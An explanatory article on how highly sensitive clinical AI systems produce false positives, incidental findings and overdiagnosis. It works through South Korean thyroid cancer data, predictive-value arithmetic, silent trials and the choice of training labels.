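# Incidental findings and overdiagnosis from highly sensitive clinical decision-support systems

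## What incidental findings, false positives and overdiagnosis are

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician findings, warnings or advice about a particular patient. Older systems apply hand-written rules, such as a warning when two drugs interact. Most newer ones are AI models trained on large collections of scans, recordings or patient records. They can mark a suspicious spot on a mammogram, or warn that a patient on a ward may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A system that misses little tends to flag more, and some of the extra flags do not benefit the patient.

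The sensitivity of a decision-support system is the share of people with a condition whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. When the condition is rare, this value can be low even for an accurate system.

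### Three different problems

A false positive is a flag for a condition the patient does not have. Suppose a woman of 50 has a routine mammogram and the software marks a shadow. The radiologist calls her back, and within weeks a needle biopsy shows that the shadow is a harmless lump. False positives are common even without AI. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cite American data on women screened every year for ten years: 56% of those who had standard digital mammograms, and 50% of those who had a newer three-dimensional kind, could expect at least one false-positive recall.

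An incidental finding is an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the test. For example, a man has a CT scan for pain in his lower right abdomen, and the top few slices show a small nodule in his lung. The nodule is real, but it may be an old scar or an early cancer. Cancer is more likely if he has smoked heavily for decades. The finding is incidental whether or not it turns out to matter, because the doctor ordered the scan for another reason.

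Overdiagnosis is a correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have caused the patient symptoms or death. For example, a 45-year-old woman has an ultrasound of her neck at a health check, and it shows a tumour 8 millimetres across. A surgeon removes her thyroid, and the pathologist correctly identifies papillary cancer, the most common thyroid cancer. She takes hormone tablets for the rest of her life. If she had skipped the ultrasound, she would have died of a stroke at 88 without ever knowing about the tumour.

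An incidental finding can turn out to be a false positive, an overdiagnosis or a dangerous disease caught in time. A false positive cannot also be an overdiagnosis, because a false positive means the disease is absent, while overdiagnosis requires it to be present. Accuracy studies therefore count an overdiagnosed cancer as a true positive, which improves the system's score.

The literature uses terms inconsistently. Wang and colleagues use "over-detection" only for false positives, meaning findings that prove benign, and distinguish it from overdiagnosis. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, use "overdetection" for real but harmless cancers.

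An incidental finding, a false positive or an overdiagnosis can start a cascade, which is a chain of further tests and treatments. Researchers call these tests and treatments low-value care when they bring little or no benefit for their cost and risk, and overuse when the likely harm exceeds the likely benefit.

### Why overdiagnosis is invisible in a single patient

Five years after her operation, the woman with the thyroid tumour is alive and well. The surgery may have saved her life, or the tumour might have remained harmless for forty years. Nobody can tell which, because removing the tumour made it impossible to see how it would have developed. She and her surgeon will probably both credit the ultrasound for her survival.

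Survival statistics can also mislead, because earlier diagnosis lengthens measured survival even when it doesn't delay death. *Incidental Findings and Low-Value Care* (Davenport, 2023) gives the example of a cancer that becomes visible on a scan two years after it starts, causes symptoms at three years and kills at five. A patient diagnosed from symptoms survives two years after diagnosis, while one diagnosed as soon as the cancer is visible on a scan survives three. Measured survival is 50% longer, but both patients die five years after the cancer starts. The extra year is lead time, which is how much earlier a test finds a disease than symptoms would have.

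Scans also find slow-growing disease more readily than fast-growing disease. Davenport compares a harmless pancreatic cyst, visible throughout the twenty years from age 50 to 69, with an aggressive pancreatic tumour that is visible and still operable for perhaps one year. A single scan at a random time in those years will catch the cyst every time and the operable tumour about one time in twenty. Epidemiologists call this length bias. Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which the disease progresses too slowly ever to harm the patient.

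Overdiagnosis can raise survival rates without preventing any deaths. In a hypothetical town, ten people a year develop symptoms of a cancer and five of them die of it within five years, so five-year survival is 50%. If a new test adds ninety harmless cases a year, survival rises to 95% even though the same five people die.

Researchers can detect overdiagnosis by comparing whole populations and counting deaths among everyone, including people who were never diagnosed. If a new test finds dangerous cancers early enough to cure them, deaths should fall. If diagnoses multiply and deaths do not fall, most of the extra cancers were probably harmless. However, a true rise in the disease together with better treatment would produce the same pattern. Ruling this out requires other evidence, and there is an unusual amount of it from South Korea.

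### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer-screening programme in 1999 that did not cover the thyroid. But clinics already owned ultrasound machines, and many offered a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Davenport incorrectly describes this as government-sponsored thyroid screening. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer “Epidemic”* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) drew the world's attention to the result. The rate of thyroid-cancer diagnosis in 2011 was fifteen times that of 1993, but the death rate had not changed.

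*Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) later used national insurance and death records to count cases year by year among adults aged 20 and over. The postoperative complications in the study were vocal cord paralysis and damage to the glands that regulate calcium.

| Year | New diagnoses | Patients with complications of thyroid surgery | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
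|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2009 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

About 93% of the patients had surgery.

Park, Oh and colleagues reviewed the medical records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008. Incidence rose 6.4-fold between 1999 and 2008, and tumours under 20 millimetres accounted for 94.4% of the increase. Median tumour size fell from 18 to 8 millimetres. Tumours of 30 millimetres or more found because of symptoms would have increased if the disease itself had become more common, but they did not.

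Kang and colleagues found evidence of thyroid cancer overdiagnosis by comparing Koreans across income groups. In 2012, thyroid cancer was diagnosed in 148 per 100,000 of the richest fifth and 85 per 100,000 of the poorest fifth. Richer people were also about twice as likely to have had thyroid screening, yet the poorest fifth had the highest death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which doctors seldom overdiagnose, richer people had both fewer cases and fewer deaths. The thyroid cancer pattern is hard to explain except by differences in screening.

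In 2014 eight Korean doctors formed a coalition against overdiagnosis and published an open letter blaming ultrasound screening. Thyroid cancer operations fell by 35% within a year, according to Lit Hub's *How Overdiagnosing Can Go Terribly Wrong*. The doctors' role in this decline is disputed. Oh, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea*, date the turning point to 2012 and suspect earlier changes in the guidelines on examining thyroid nodules as a cause. Both explanations could be right, because the counts by Kang and colleagues show diagnoses falling by only 3% in 2013 and then by a quarter in 2014. The guidelines may have stopped the rise, and the public argument may have caused the steep fall that followed.

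The yearly number of thyroid cancer deaths in Korea barely changed, but the population was ageing, so the usual summary that deaths "stayed flat" needs some care. *Long-Term Changes in the Mortality Rates of Thyroid Cancer in Korea* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that the age-adjusted death rate rose until 2002 and has fallen steadily since. Early detection may have contributed to that fall. Even if it accounted for the whole decline, the comparison would be, very roughly, a few hundred avoided deaths a year against tens of thousands of extra diagnoses.

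*Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports a more worrying figure. The study followed 434,228 patients and calculated deaths from thyroid cancer per patient instead of per inhabitant. The rate was 0.76 per 1,000 person-years for patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues ask whether doctors are now overlooking high-risk patients.

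Part of that rise occurred because fewer harmless cases were diagnosed, which increases deaths per patient even if no more people die. But incidence fell by a little under half, which would not quite double the rate, and the rate more than tripled. The end of follow-up in 2019 probably explains part of the remainder. The most aggressive cancers kill early, so patients diagnosed in 2018 were followed mostly during the months when their risk of death was highest. Deaths within a year of diagnosis, which avoid this distortion, returned to a level similar to that of 2005–2011. On balance, the rise looks more like the result of diagnosing fewer harmless cancers than of missing many dangerous ones, though the insurance data contain no tumour stages and cannot settle the question.

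Thyroid cancer has again been Korea's most common cancer since 2019, as Park, Jung and colleagues report in *Cancer Statistics in Korea*. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types*, report 35,440 new cases in 2023, up from 3,407 in 1999. Financial News (2026) put the latest five-year survival rate at 100.2%. The official measure compares patients with people of the same age and sex in the general population, so patients were slightly more likely to be alive after five years than their peers.

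### How much there is to find on a scan

Most of the Korean patients had sought screening. The United States had no comparable wave of thyroid screening, and doctors found a large share of thyroid nodules while scanning the neck for something else. Thyroid cancer incidence still nearly tripled between 1975 and 2009, from 4.9 to 14.3 per 100,000, while mortality stayed at 0.5. Davenport argues from cases like this that an incidental finding is in effect the result of unplanned screening of a low-risk person, and is subject to all the biases of planned screening.

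Incidental findings are common. Davenport reports that 15 to 30% of all diagnostic imaging examinations and 20 to 40% of CT examinations have at least one. These ranges come from a 2010 systematic review, so they apply to human readers and older scanners.

Abnormalities themselves are even more common. According to Davenport, more than half of all CT and MRI examinations show an incidental mass in the kidney, 5 to 25% of people over 40 have a cyst in the pancreas, and high-resolution ultrasound finds a thyroid nodule in 19 to 68% of randomly chosen adults. The kidney figure alone exceeds the total for CT, probably because radiologists see many simple cysts that they do not count. Software that reported everything it could detect would include such findings.

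### Four kinds of system

How such software adds findings depends on what it is designed to do. Software that detects a single disease analyzes a test that a doctor ordered to look for that disease. The best-known examples read screening mammograms or perform computer-aided detection (CADe) during colonoscopy, marking suspected growths on the live video. Their extra findings are false positives and, when they detect small or slow-growing lesions, overdiagnoses.

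An opportunistic reader searches an existing scan or recording for conditions the test was not ordered to find. A hospital might run one on every chest CT to measure calcium in the heart's arteries, whatever the reason for the scan. Almost everything it reports is an incidental finding, usually in someone not especially likely to have the disease, so Davenport's argument applies fully.

Risk alerts in the electronic patient record recalculate a patient's chance of a condition such as sepsis as new measurements come in, and notify staff when it crosses a threshold. Their main problem is repeated false positives, which lead clinicians to respond less and less to the warnings. This is known as alert fatigue.

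Large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, can suggest diagnoses and tests from a description of a patient. Even if an LLM never analyzes an image, its suggestions can lead a doctor to order tests, each of which could produce a false positive or an incidental finding.

The worry is that these systems will cause overdiagnosis in many organs, as cheap ultrasound did with thyroid cancer in Korea, but faster and with less effort. The hope is that AI will distinguish harmless findings from dangerous ones better than people do. Wang and colleagues take that view of breast screening, citing prospective studies in which AI-assisted reading maintained or improved cancer detection while recalling fewer women. That would reduce false positives but not overdiagnosis, because a model trained on biopsy results learns to recognise cancer, and a harmless cancer is still cancer under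 the microscope. To reduce overdiagnosis, a model would have to learn which tumours go on to grow and spread. Kim and colleagues write that such an algorithm "would be very helpful" for thyroid cancer.

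## Estimate how many extra findings the system will produce

A hospital can estimate how many flags a system will raise, and how many will be wrong, before clinicians see any of them. The basic estimate requires the system's sensitivity and specificity, which vendors usually publish, and the prevalence of the disease, which is the share of examined patients who have it. Prevalence depends on the hospital's own patients, and for a rare disease it can matter more than sensitivity or specificity.

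### The predictive-value formula

As a fraction of all patients, true flags come to sensitivity × prevalence. The system wrongly flags a share of the patients without the disease equal to 1 − specificity, so false flags come to (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

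When a disease is rare, 1 − prevalence is close to 1, so even a small error rate among the many people without the disease can produce far more false flags than true ones.

Suppose a hospital runs a system on 10,000 patients a year, of whom 100 (1%) have the disease and 9,900 do not. The vendor offers two threshold settings. Setting A has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, while setting B has 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

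| | Setting A | Setting B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 80 | 95 | +15 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 5 | −15 |
| False flags | 495 | 1,485 | +990 |
| All flags | 575 | 1,580 | +1,005 |
| Positive predictive value | 13.9% | 6.0% | |

Setting B finds 15 more cases than setting A, with 66 additional false flags for each. B's overall average of about 16 false flags per true one understates this ratio because setting A would have produced most of those true flags anyway.

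Now suppose that 5 of the 15 extra patients have a form of the disease that would never have harmed them. Only 10 of the extra diagnoses can help anyone, so each useful one comes with 99 false flags, and there is one overdiagnosis for every two useful diagnoses. The predictive value of setting B is still 6.0%, because the formula counts the five harmless cases as true flags. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case and a false flag each do, which must be decided when setting the threshold.

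The extra cases may well include a higher share of harmless disease than the original 80, because a stricter setting tends to miss small and faint lesions. In Korea, small thyroid tumours accounted for nearly all of the rise in diagnoses.

Clinicians do this calculation badly in their heads. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* describes a survey of 553 American doctors, nurses and physician assistants. Attending physicians, the most senior group, estimated the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, but the range based on published evidence was 3 to 9%. For restricted blood flow to the heart after a positive stress test, they estimated 70%, but the correct range was 2 to 11%. Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland and his colleagues concluded that such errors probably contribute to overdiagnosis and overuse.

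David Larson of the American College of Radiology objected that the survey didn't cover treatment, and that doctors may correct for their overestimates when they decide what to do next. That is a fair objection to the conclusion about overuse. But a committee choosing a system is less likely to make that correction, because it has no patient in front of it. A forecast in counts of patients, like the table above, is therefore safer than a pair of percentages.

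### Why test results overstate predictive value

The FDA (2026) published test results for a tool that Aidoc sells to hospitals. The tool checks CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for 11 urgent conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and abscess, and alerts staff to scans that need early attention. Aidoc tested the tool on 280 scans for each condition, about half of which showed the condition.

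In the test set, 139 scans showed an abscess and 141 did not. Sensitivity was 95% and specificity 95.7%, which works out to 132 true flags and 6 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 96%. Among 10,000 patients of whom 1% have an abscess, the same error rates would produce 95 true flags and 426 false ones, a predictive value of 18%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the predictive value would be 10%.

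A test set rich in disease is an efficient way to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Collecting 139 abscesses at a prevalence of 1% would take about 14,000 scans, and three senior radiologists had to establish the correct answer for each scan in the study. But the predictive value measured on such a set does not apply to a ward with a different prevalence. The FDA summary mentions that Aidoc assessed predictive values but gives no figures.

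The ordinary prevalence of a finding is often low. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) lists how often 14 findings occurred in one radiology dataset. Ten occurred in fewer than 3% of cases, and the rarest occurred in 0.35%.

The same effect appears in research benchmarks. *Super-Generalist* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes SuG, a model that checks abdominal CT scans for dozens of diseases. On the public Merlin dataset, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, was 80.8% on equal numbers of patients with and without each condition, but 60.7% on the full test set. Its AUC was 85% in both cases. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it, so prevalence does not affect it. A buyer therefore can't estimate the number of false positives from AUC alone.

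Using the local prevalence in the formula solves part of the problem, but specificity is still uncertain, which can greatly change the number of false flags for rare conditions. Aidoc's specificity estimate for abscess is based on 141 scans and has a 95% confidence interval of 91% to 98.4%. Among 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 1%, that range means about 160 to 890 false flags.

The tool's thresholds also provide a real example of settings A and B. Each condition has a default threshold and four alternatives. For abscess, the most sensitive alternative has a sensitivity of 99.3% and a specificity of 87.2%, while the most specific has a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 98.6%. In the same 10,000 patients, the most sensitive threshold would find about 5 more abscesses than the most specific one and raise about 1,130 more false flags, or about 220 for each extra abscess. The entire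 gain in sensitivity comes from 7 scans in the test set.

### When one model checks for many conditions

A model that makes one check with a specificity of 99% falsely flags 1% of healthy patients. If it makes 50 such checks on every scan and their errors are independent, about 39% of healthy patients will get at least one false flag, because the chance of getting none is 0.99^50, or about 0.61.

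Real errors are rarely independent. A patient who moves during the scan may set off several checks at once, and the same inflamed stretch of bowel can resemble both appendicitis and an abscess. Correlation changes how false flags are distributed among patients but not their average total, which is 500 when the 50 checks are run on 1,000 healthy patients. With independent errors, those flags fall on about 395 people. If all 50 checks went wrong on the same patients, 10 people would receive 50 false flags each. If no two checks went wrong on the same patient, 500 people would receive one each.

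A hospital has reason to forecast both the number of flags and the number of patients who will have them. A radiologist can often dismiss five false flags on one blurred scan at a glance, but the same number spread across five patients means five scans to recheck and perhaps five conversations.

The same calculation gives a lower rate of false flags for Aidoc's tool than for the 50-check example, but the rate is still substantial. The tool's 11 checks have specificities from 95.7% to 99.3%. If their errors were independent, about 24% of patients with none of the 11 conditions would get at least one false flag. The figure would be about 4% if the errors overlapped completely and about 27% if they never overlapped. Aidoc used 1,769 different scans for the 11 tests, and many scans were used in more than one test, but the FDA summary reports each condition separately, so the overlap in errors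 is unknown.

Other companies are adding checks quickly. *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that, with a third clearance, the company a2z's three products together cover 26 findings on one CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis. One of these products covers seven of the findings, and a2z tested it on 675 scans from 12 sites, according to the regulator's record reproduced in Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage*. Specificity was 98.1% for small bowel obstruction but 88.6% for free air, meaning gas that has escaped into the abdomen. The free air check alone would therefore wrongly flag about 11% of patients who don't have free air.

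Some of a2z's checks are nearly the same. Two of the three products look for a kidney swollen with urine, and two look for an enlarged aorta, with different definitions. Their errors will almost certainly overlap. Because the company tested each product's findings separately, a hospital that runs all three has to measure the combined rate itself.

A false flag from these products does limited harm. The flag moves a scan up the queue, and a radiologist reads every scan in full whether or not it is flagged. The conditions are also mostly emergencies, which leaves little room for overdiagnosis. The same error rates would cause much more trouble in software that looks for conditions opportunistically, because doctors would have to decide whether to follow up flags in people who had no symptoms of the condition.

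SuG, an example of broader coverage, checks one abdominal CT for 54 diseases, with an average sensitivity of 85.0% and specificity of 84.9%. At those rates, a patient with none of the 54 diseases would receive about eight false flags. If the errors were independent, almost every such patient would get at least one. Specificity varies by organ, from 75.9% for the gallbladder to 93.3% for the oesophagus.

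Zhang and colleagues chose the measures to compare research models, so it would be unfair to treat that figure as a forecast for a finished product. A hospital would set much stricter thresholds and accept a lower sensitivity. To reduce false flags to one per healthy patient, the system would need an average specificity of about 98.1%. That count would still leave out correct but unimportant findings, such as the liver and kidney cysts among SuG's labels. A hospital can avoid those flags only by deciding which conditions are worth checking for.

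The publicity for some models doesn't yet include the figures needed to forecast how many extra findings they will produce. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) announced Percival, an opportunistic reader trained on about 400,000 CT scans. It reports that Percival flagged pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia much more reliably than a similar model, but gives no specificity for any of them. Percival is still in preclinical testing. A hospital considering such a model would need the error rate for each condition at the threshold it intends to use.

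### What a better model changes

Settings A and B belong to the same model, and moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A better model can reduce both missed cases and false alarms because it separates the scores of sick and healthy patients better. SuG's closest competitor had an average sensitivity of 81.8% and an average specificity of 81.9%. For a disease with a prevalence of 1%, SuG's averages would produce about 3 more true flags and 300 fewer false ones per 10,000 patients than the competitor's.

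Aidoc advertises a much larger improvement, with roughly a tenth as many false alerts as earlier tools that each looked for a single condition. The comparison is the company's own, so buyers should ask for the numbers behind it. But some reduction is plausible, which weakens the common argument that a highly sensitive system must overwhelm clinicians with false alarms.

Overdiagnosis does not shrink in the same way. In the earlier example, a perfect model would flag all 100 patients with the disease and none of the other 9,900, giving it a predictive value of 100%. Those 100 would still include the 5 patients whose disease would never have harmed them and whom setting A would not have flagged, along with any other harmless cases.

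### Use a silent trial to get the local figures

In a silent trial, the system scores real patients as they come in, but clinicians do not see the results. Software companies often call this shadow mode. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials of medical AI in 16 countries.

A model's accuracy can fall far below its published figure at this stage. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance. The researchers traced the failure to a different mix of ages, a change in how often the left or right kidney was affected, and a new image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Any forecast based on the original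 AUC would have been useless, and the researchers discovered this without harming any patients.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends shadow mode because it captures the actual mix of cases and the variation in how staff acquire images, which older data may lack. A hospital needs the following figures for its forecast, and a shadow-mode trial can supply most of them.

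| Local figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Eligible patients per month | The system's log |
| Flags per 1,000 patients at each threshold | The logged scores, recounted at different thresholds |
| Patients with at least one flag, and flags per patient | The log, which shows the real overlap between checks |
| Share of flags that are correct | Clinicians' review of the flagged cases |
| Correct flags that staff had not already reported | Comparison with the signed reports |
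| Prevalence and missed cases | Later diagnoses in the patient records, plus a reviewed sample of unflagged patients |
| Tests, visits and cost per flag | The hospital's past follow-up of similar findings |
| Share of correct flags that are overdiagnoses | Long-term trials and population studies |

A hospital that forgets to compare the system's flags with signed reports would credit the software with diagnoses its radiologists were already making. If radiologists already mention 70 of the 80 cases that setting A flags, the system adds 10 cases, while most of its 495 false flags may be new.

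A silent trial can give a precise estimate of the false-alarm rate much sooner than of the rate of missed disease. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration in adult hospitals* found that silent evaluations lasted 4.4 months on average, ranging from half a month to 10 months. In 4.4 months, the hospital in the example would see about 3,700 patients, of whom 37 have the disease. That is enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about one percentage point, but a sensitivity of 80% only to within about 13.

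Reviewing unflagged patients at random finds few of the missed cases. Setting A leaves 9,425 people unflagged and misses 20 cases among them, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one missed case. Hospitals learn of most of the others only through later diagnoses, and cases that never cause symptoms may never be found.

Flagged cases need more than one reviewer, because experts often disagree. In *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025) asked seven doctors to diagnose the same 360 written consultations. The doctors often disagreed with each other more than the AI models disagreed with them. Doctors may disagree less about scans than about written consultations, but one reviewer's opinion is still a weak basis for deciding whether a flag is false.

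*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy and monitor AI, notes that silent trials lack formal guidance and vary widely in terminology and reporting. A hospital should therefore decide before the trial begins what counts as a correct flag and how many flags per week would be too many for its staff.

A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will react. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes the rollout of AI Consult, an LLM-based tool, at the clinic operator Penda Health. The tool ran in shadow mode for clinicians in the comparison group, so Penda could log the alerts they would have received. Once other clinicians began using it openly, their feedback led to further work on its thresholds and instructions, to prevent alert fatigue. Observers also found that slow computer systems were delaying the advice during visits, which testing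 before the launch had not revealed.

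## Choose which conditions the system should report

Some models can now detect far more conditions than a hospital would want to act on. DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, has released DAMO RADAR, which recognises 146 abdominal conditions on one contrast-enhanced CT scan, according to 中国新闻网's *中国团队研发医疗影像模型 可一次性识别146种腹部病症* (2026). Someone has to decide which of these conditions the system will report to doctors. Each reported condition adds false positives, and some also add overdiagnoses that better accuracy will not remove.

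Developers make an earlier, less visible choice when they decide what counts as a correct answer in the training data. Nearly all cancer models learn to find what a pathologist would call cancer, whether or not it would go on to harm the patient.

### What a model learns from a pathologist's label

*Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (Adamson and Welch, 2019), the best-known statement of the problem, starts from how developers train such a model. They label each image "cancer" or "not cancer" according to the biopsy, and the model learns which features go with which label. The label records a pathologist's judgement of how some cells looked at one moment. It does not record what the tumour did over the following years, which is what patients want to know. Training on more of these labels therefore improves the model's predictions of the pathologist's judgement without improving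 its predictions of what will happen to the patient.

Healthcare IT News quotes their conclusion that machine diagnoses will be more consistent than human ones but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". They also expect AI to make reading tissue samples cheaper and faster, so doctors will examine more tissue from more patients and have more chances to overdiagnose.

Pathologists also disagree with each other about the same biopsy. They disagree little about large, obvious cancers and much more about tiny, early ones, as Adamson and Welch point out in a Miami Herald op-ed, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*. Most of the extra findings from a more sensitive model are tiny, early cancers, for which the labels are least reliable.

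After hospitals in Taiwan began promoting CT screening for lung cancer to people at low risk, diagnoses of early-stage disease in women rose by 12.1 per 100,000. MDedge reports that late-stage diagnoses went from 18.7 to 19.3 per 100,000 rather than falling, so many of the extra tumours were probably harmless. They still met the definition of cancer, and a model trained on them would learn to find more like them.

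Whether a model trained on diagnostic labels increases overdiagnosis depends on which extra tumours it finds. It could still do good if these were mostly fast-growing cancers that radiologists overlook. The label also predicts early death much better for some diseases than for others. A diagnosis of pancreatic adenocarcinoma, the common and aggressive form of pancreatic cancer, predicts it fairly well, while a diagnosis of a small papillary thyroid cancer hardly does so at all.

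### Changing the label

Adamson and Welch propose a third label between "cancer" and "not cancer". A diverse panel of pathologists would examine every biopsy in the training set, and the cases they disagreed on would go into the middle category. A patient with such a result could reasonably be more optimistic and might choose a less invasive treatment.

Current practice tends to leave out the grey area that Adamson and Welch want to keep. *Inference of core needle biopsy whole slide images requiring definitive therapy* describes a model for prostate biopsies whose developers began with 1,321 slides showing cancer. The paper's consensus set lists only the 1,011 slides whose classification two senior pathologists agreed on. The other 310, almost a quarter, were the grey area.

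A panel costs several times as much as one pathologist, but that problem can be solved. A more serious problem is that agreement on a diagnosis does not show whether the condition is harmful. Pathologists can agree unanimously that an 8-millimetre thyroid tumour is papillary cancer, and the patient may still have been better off not knowing. The middle category would catch doubtful diagnoses, but it would miss cases of overdiagnosis in which the pathologists are confident.

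Another remedy is to train the model to report only aggressive disease. Prostate cancer is well suited to this because pathologists already grade it and doctors monitor many low-grade cancers instead of treating them. The biopsy model above sorts cancers into "indolent", for which guidelines allow monitoring, and "aggressive", for which they call for treatment. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* applies a similar approach to MRI scans to help men with indolent cancer avoid a biopsy.

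These labels are still grades assigned under a microscope, but grade predicts death from prostate cancer much better than a diagnosis of cancer alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, a 2026 review, notes that grading models perform well on average but vary most in the borderline cases where the grade decides the treatment. It also warns that prostate AI that only raises sensitivity could repeat the history of the PSA blood test, which found many cancers that did not need to be found.

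The most direct remedy is to train the system on what later happened to patients. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley researcher quoted in the Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse*, recommends this over training a model to copy human judgment. The Lown Institute also reports a proposal by Australian researchers to use autopsies, which reveal cancers that people had when they died but that did not kill them. Records from trials of watchful waiting, in which doctors monitored tumours without treating them, are another possible source.

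A model for pancreatic cysts comes close to this idea. Its developers used more than 23,000 scan reports from 8,707 patients and checked who was diagnosed with pancreatic cancer or a high-grade precancerous change within a year. After they excluded reports that already described a suspicious mass, the model flagged about 82% of the scans that preceded such a diagnosis and 9% of the others, according to In Touch with Science's *AI could help gauge cancer risk after a scan* (2026). If 1% of 10,000 cyst scans preceded such a diagnosis, the model would flag 82 of those scans and 891 others, so about one flag in twelve would be useful. Many of these patients would otherwise have repeat scans for years, so a model used this way could still reduce follow-up.

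Outcome labels also have problems. Surgeons remove most cancers before anyone can see how they would have progressed. Patients in watchful-waiting studies usually had lower-risk tumours from the start. Autopsies are now uncommon and seldom come with a matching scan taken years earlier. A label that takes fifteen years to obtain also reflects the scanners and treatments in use fifteen years ago. The cyst model avoids the wait by predicting only one year ahead, but a cancer found within that year may have been found because doctors happened to look for it.

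Treatment can also cause the opposite error, by making real disease look like overdiagnosis. Capurro, Coghlan and Pires (2022), in *How data can help prevent overdiagnosis*, suggest using long-term records to find groups of patients whom a diagnosis barely affects. In a pilot study, they examined hospital patients whom an algorithm had flagged for sepsis and who then met the official definition of sepsis. Almost 5% had a course that looked identical to that of patients who never developed it. Some of them may have been overdiagnosed, but others may have had real sepsis and recovered quickly because they got antibiotics in time, and a model that learned to ignore patients like these would be dangerous.

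A hospital choosing among products today can usefully ask each vendor what label it used to develop its system. If the label was something like "biopsy-confirmed cancer", the hospital will need to look elsewhere for evidence about overdiagnosis.

### The case for reading existing scans

Opportunistic reading makes it harder to choose which conditions to report, because nobody suspected them beforehand. Its advocates have a good argument, since the patient has already paid for the scan and received the radiation. China alone performs more than 100 million CT scans without contrast dye each year, at about 200 yuan each (陈, 2026, *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*). Some of the diseases visible on these scans are common, treatable and regularly missed.

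Running the software may cost very little, but each flag can lead to a telephone call, another scan and sometimes a biopsy. When deciding whether the system should report a condition, it is therefore sensible to compare the number of these follow-up steps with the number of people who end up better off.

### Calcium in the heart's arteries

Calcium in the coronary arteries is a sign of atherosclerosis, the build-up that causes most heart attacks. Doctors can order a dedicated scan to measure it, but it is also visible on ordinary chest CTs. These outnumber the dedicated scans by 15 to 1, according to *Incidental Coronary Artery Calcification and the Risk of Major Adverse Cardiovascular Outcomes*.

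Coronary artery calcium is also very common. *Coronary artery calcium score*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled analysis of 94 studies in which 52% of people having a chest CT for another reason had some. In a second analysis, of 51,582 patients followed for about four years, those with calcium were roughly twice as likely to die as those without it. The finding is therefore informative, but a model that reports it will correctly flag about half the people it examines.

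Unlike most incidental findings, coronary calcium has a cheap and well-tested treatment in statins, which lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT* explains that the 2026 American guideline recommends statins even for people with mild calcium, whatever their cholesterol level, and counts calcium on an ordinary chest CT as evidence of disease.

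Telling doctors about the calcium changes what they prescribe. In *Reporting the Presence of Coronary Artery Calcium in the Final Impression*, Fisher, Vandehei and colleagues (2020) reviewed 5,043 chest CTs, of which 63% showed calcium, and linked its mention in the report's conclusion to more appropriate statin use. In the NOTIFY-1 trial at Stanford (Sandhu and colleagues, 2023), an AI algorithm searched old chest CTs of people who were not taking statins, and a radiologist confirmed the calcium. The researchers then randomly assigned 173 patients either to usual care or to notification, in which the patient and the family doctor learned of the finding. Within six months, 51% of the notified group had a statin prescription, compared with 7% of the usual-care group. But 15% of those notified also had further tests for coronary disease, compared with 2% of the usual-care group.

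NOTIFY-1 was far too small and short to measure an effect on heart attacks, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose such patients have an 8% chance of a heart attack or stroke over ten years and a statin cuts this by a quarter, or two percentage points. Preventing one event would then mean notifying about 110 people, of whom about 50 would start a statin because of the message and about 14 would have a heart test they would not otherwise have had. Many doctors would accept those numbers for a cheap drug with mild side effects.

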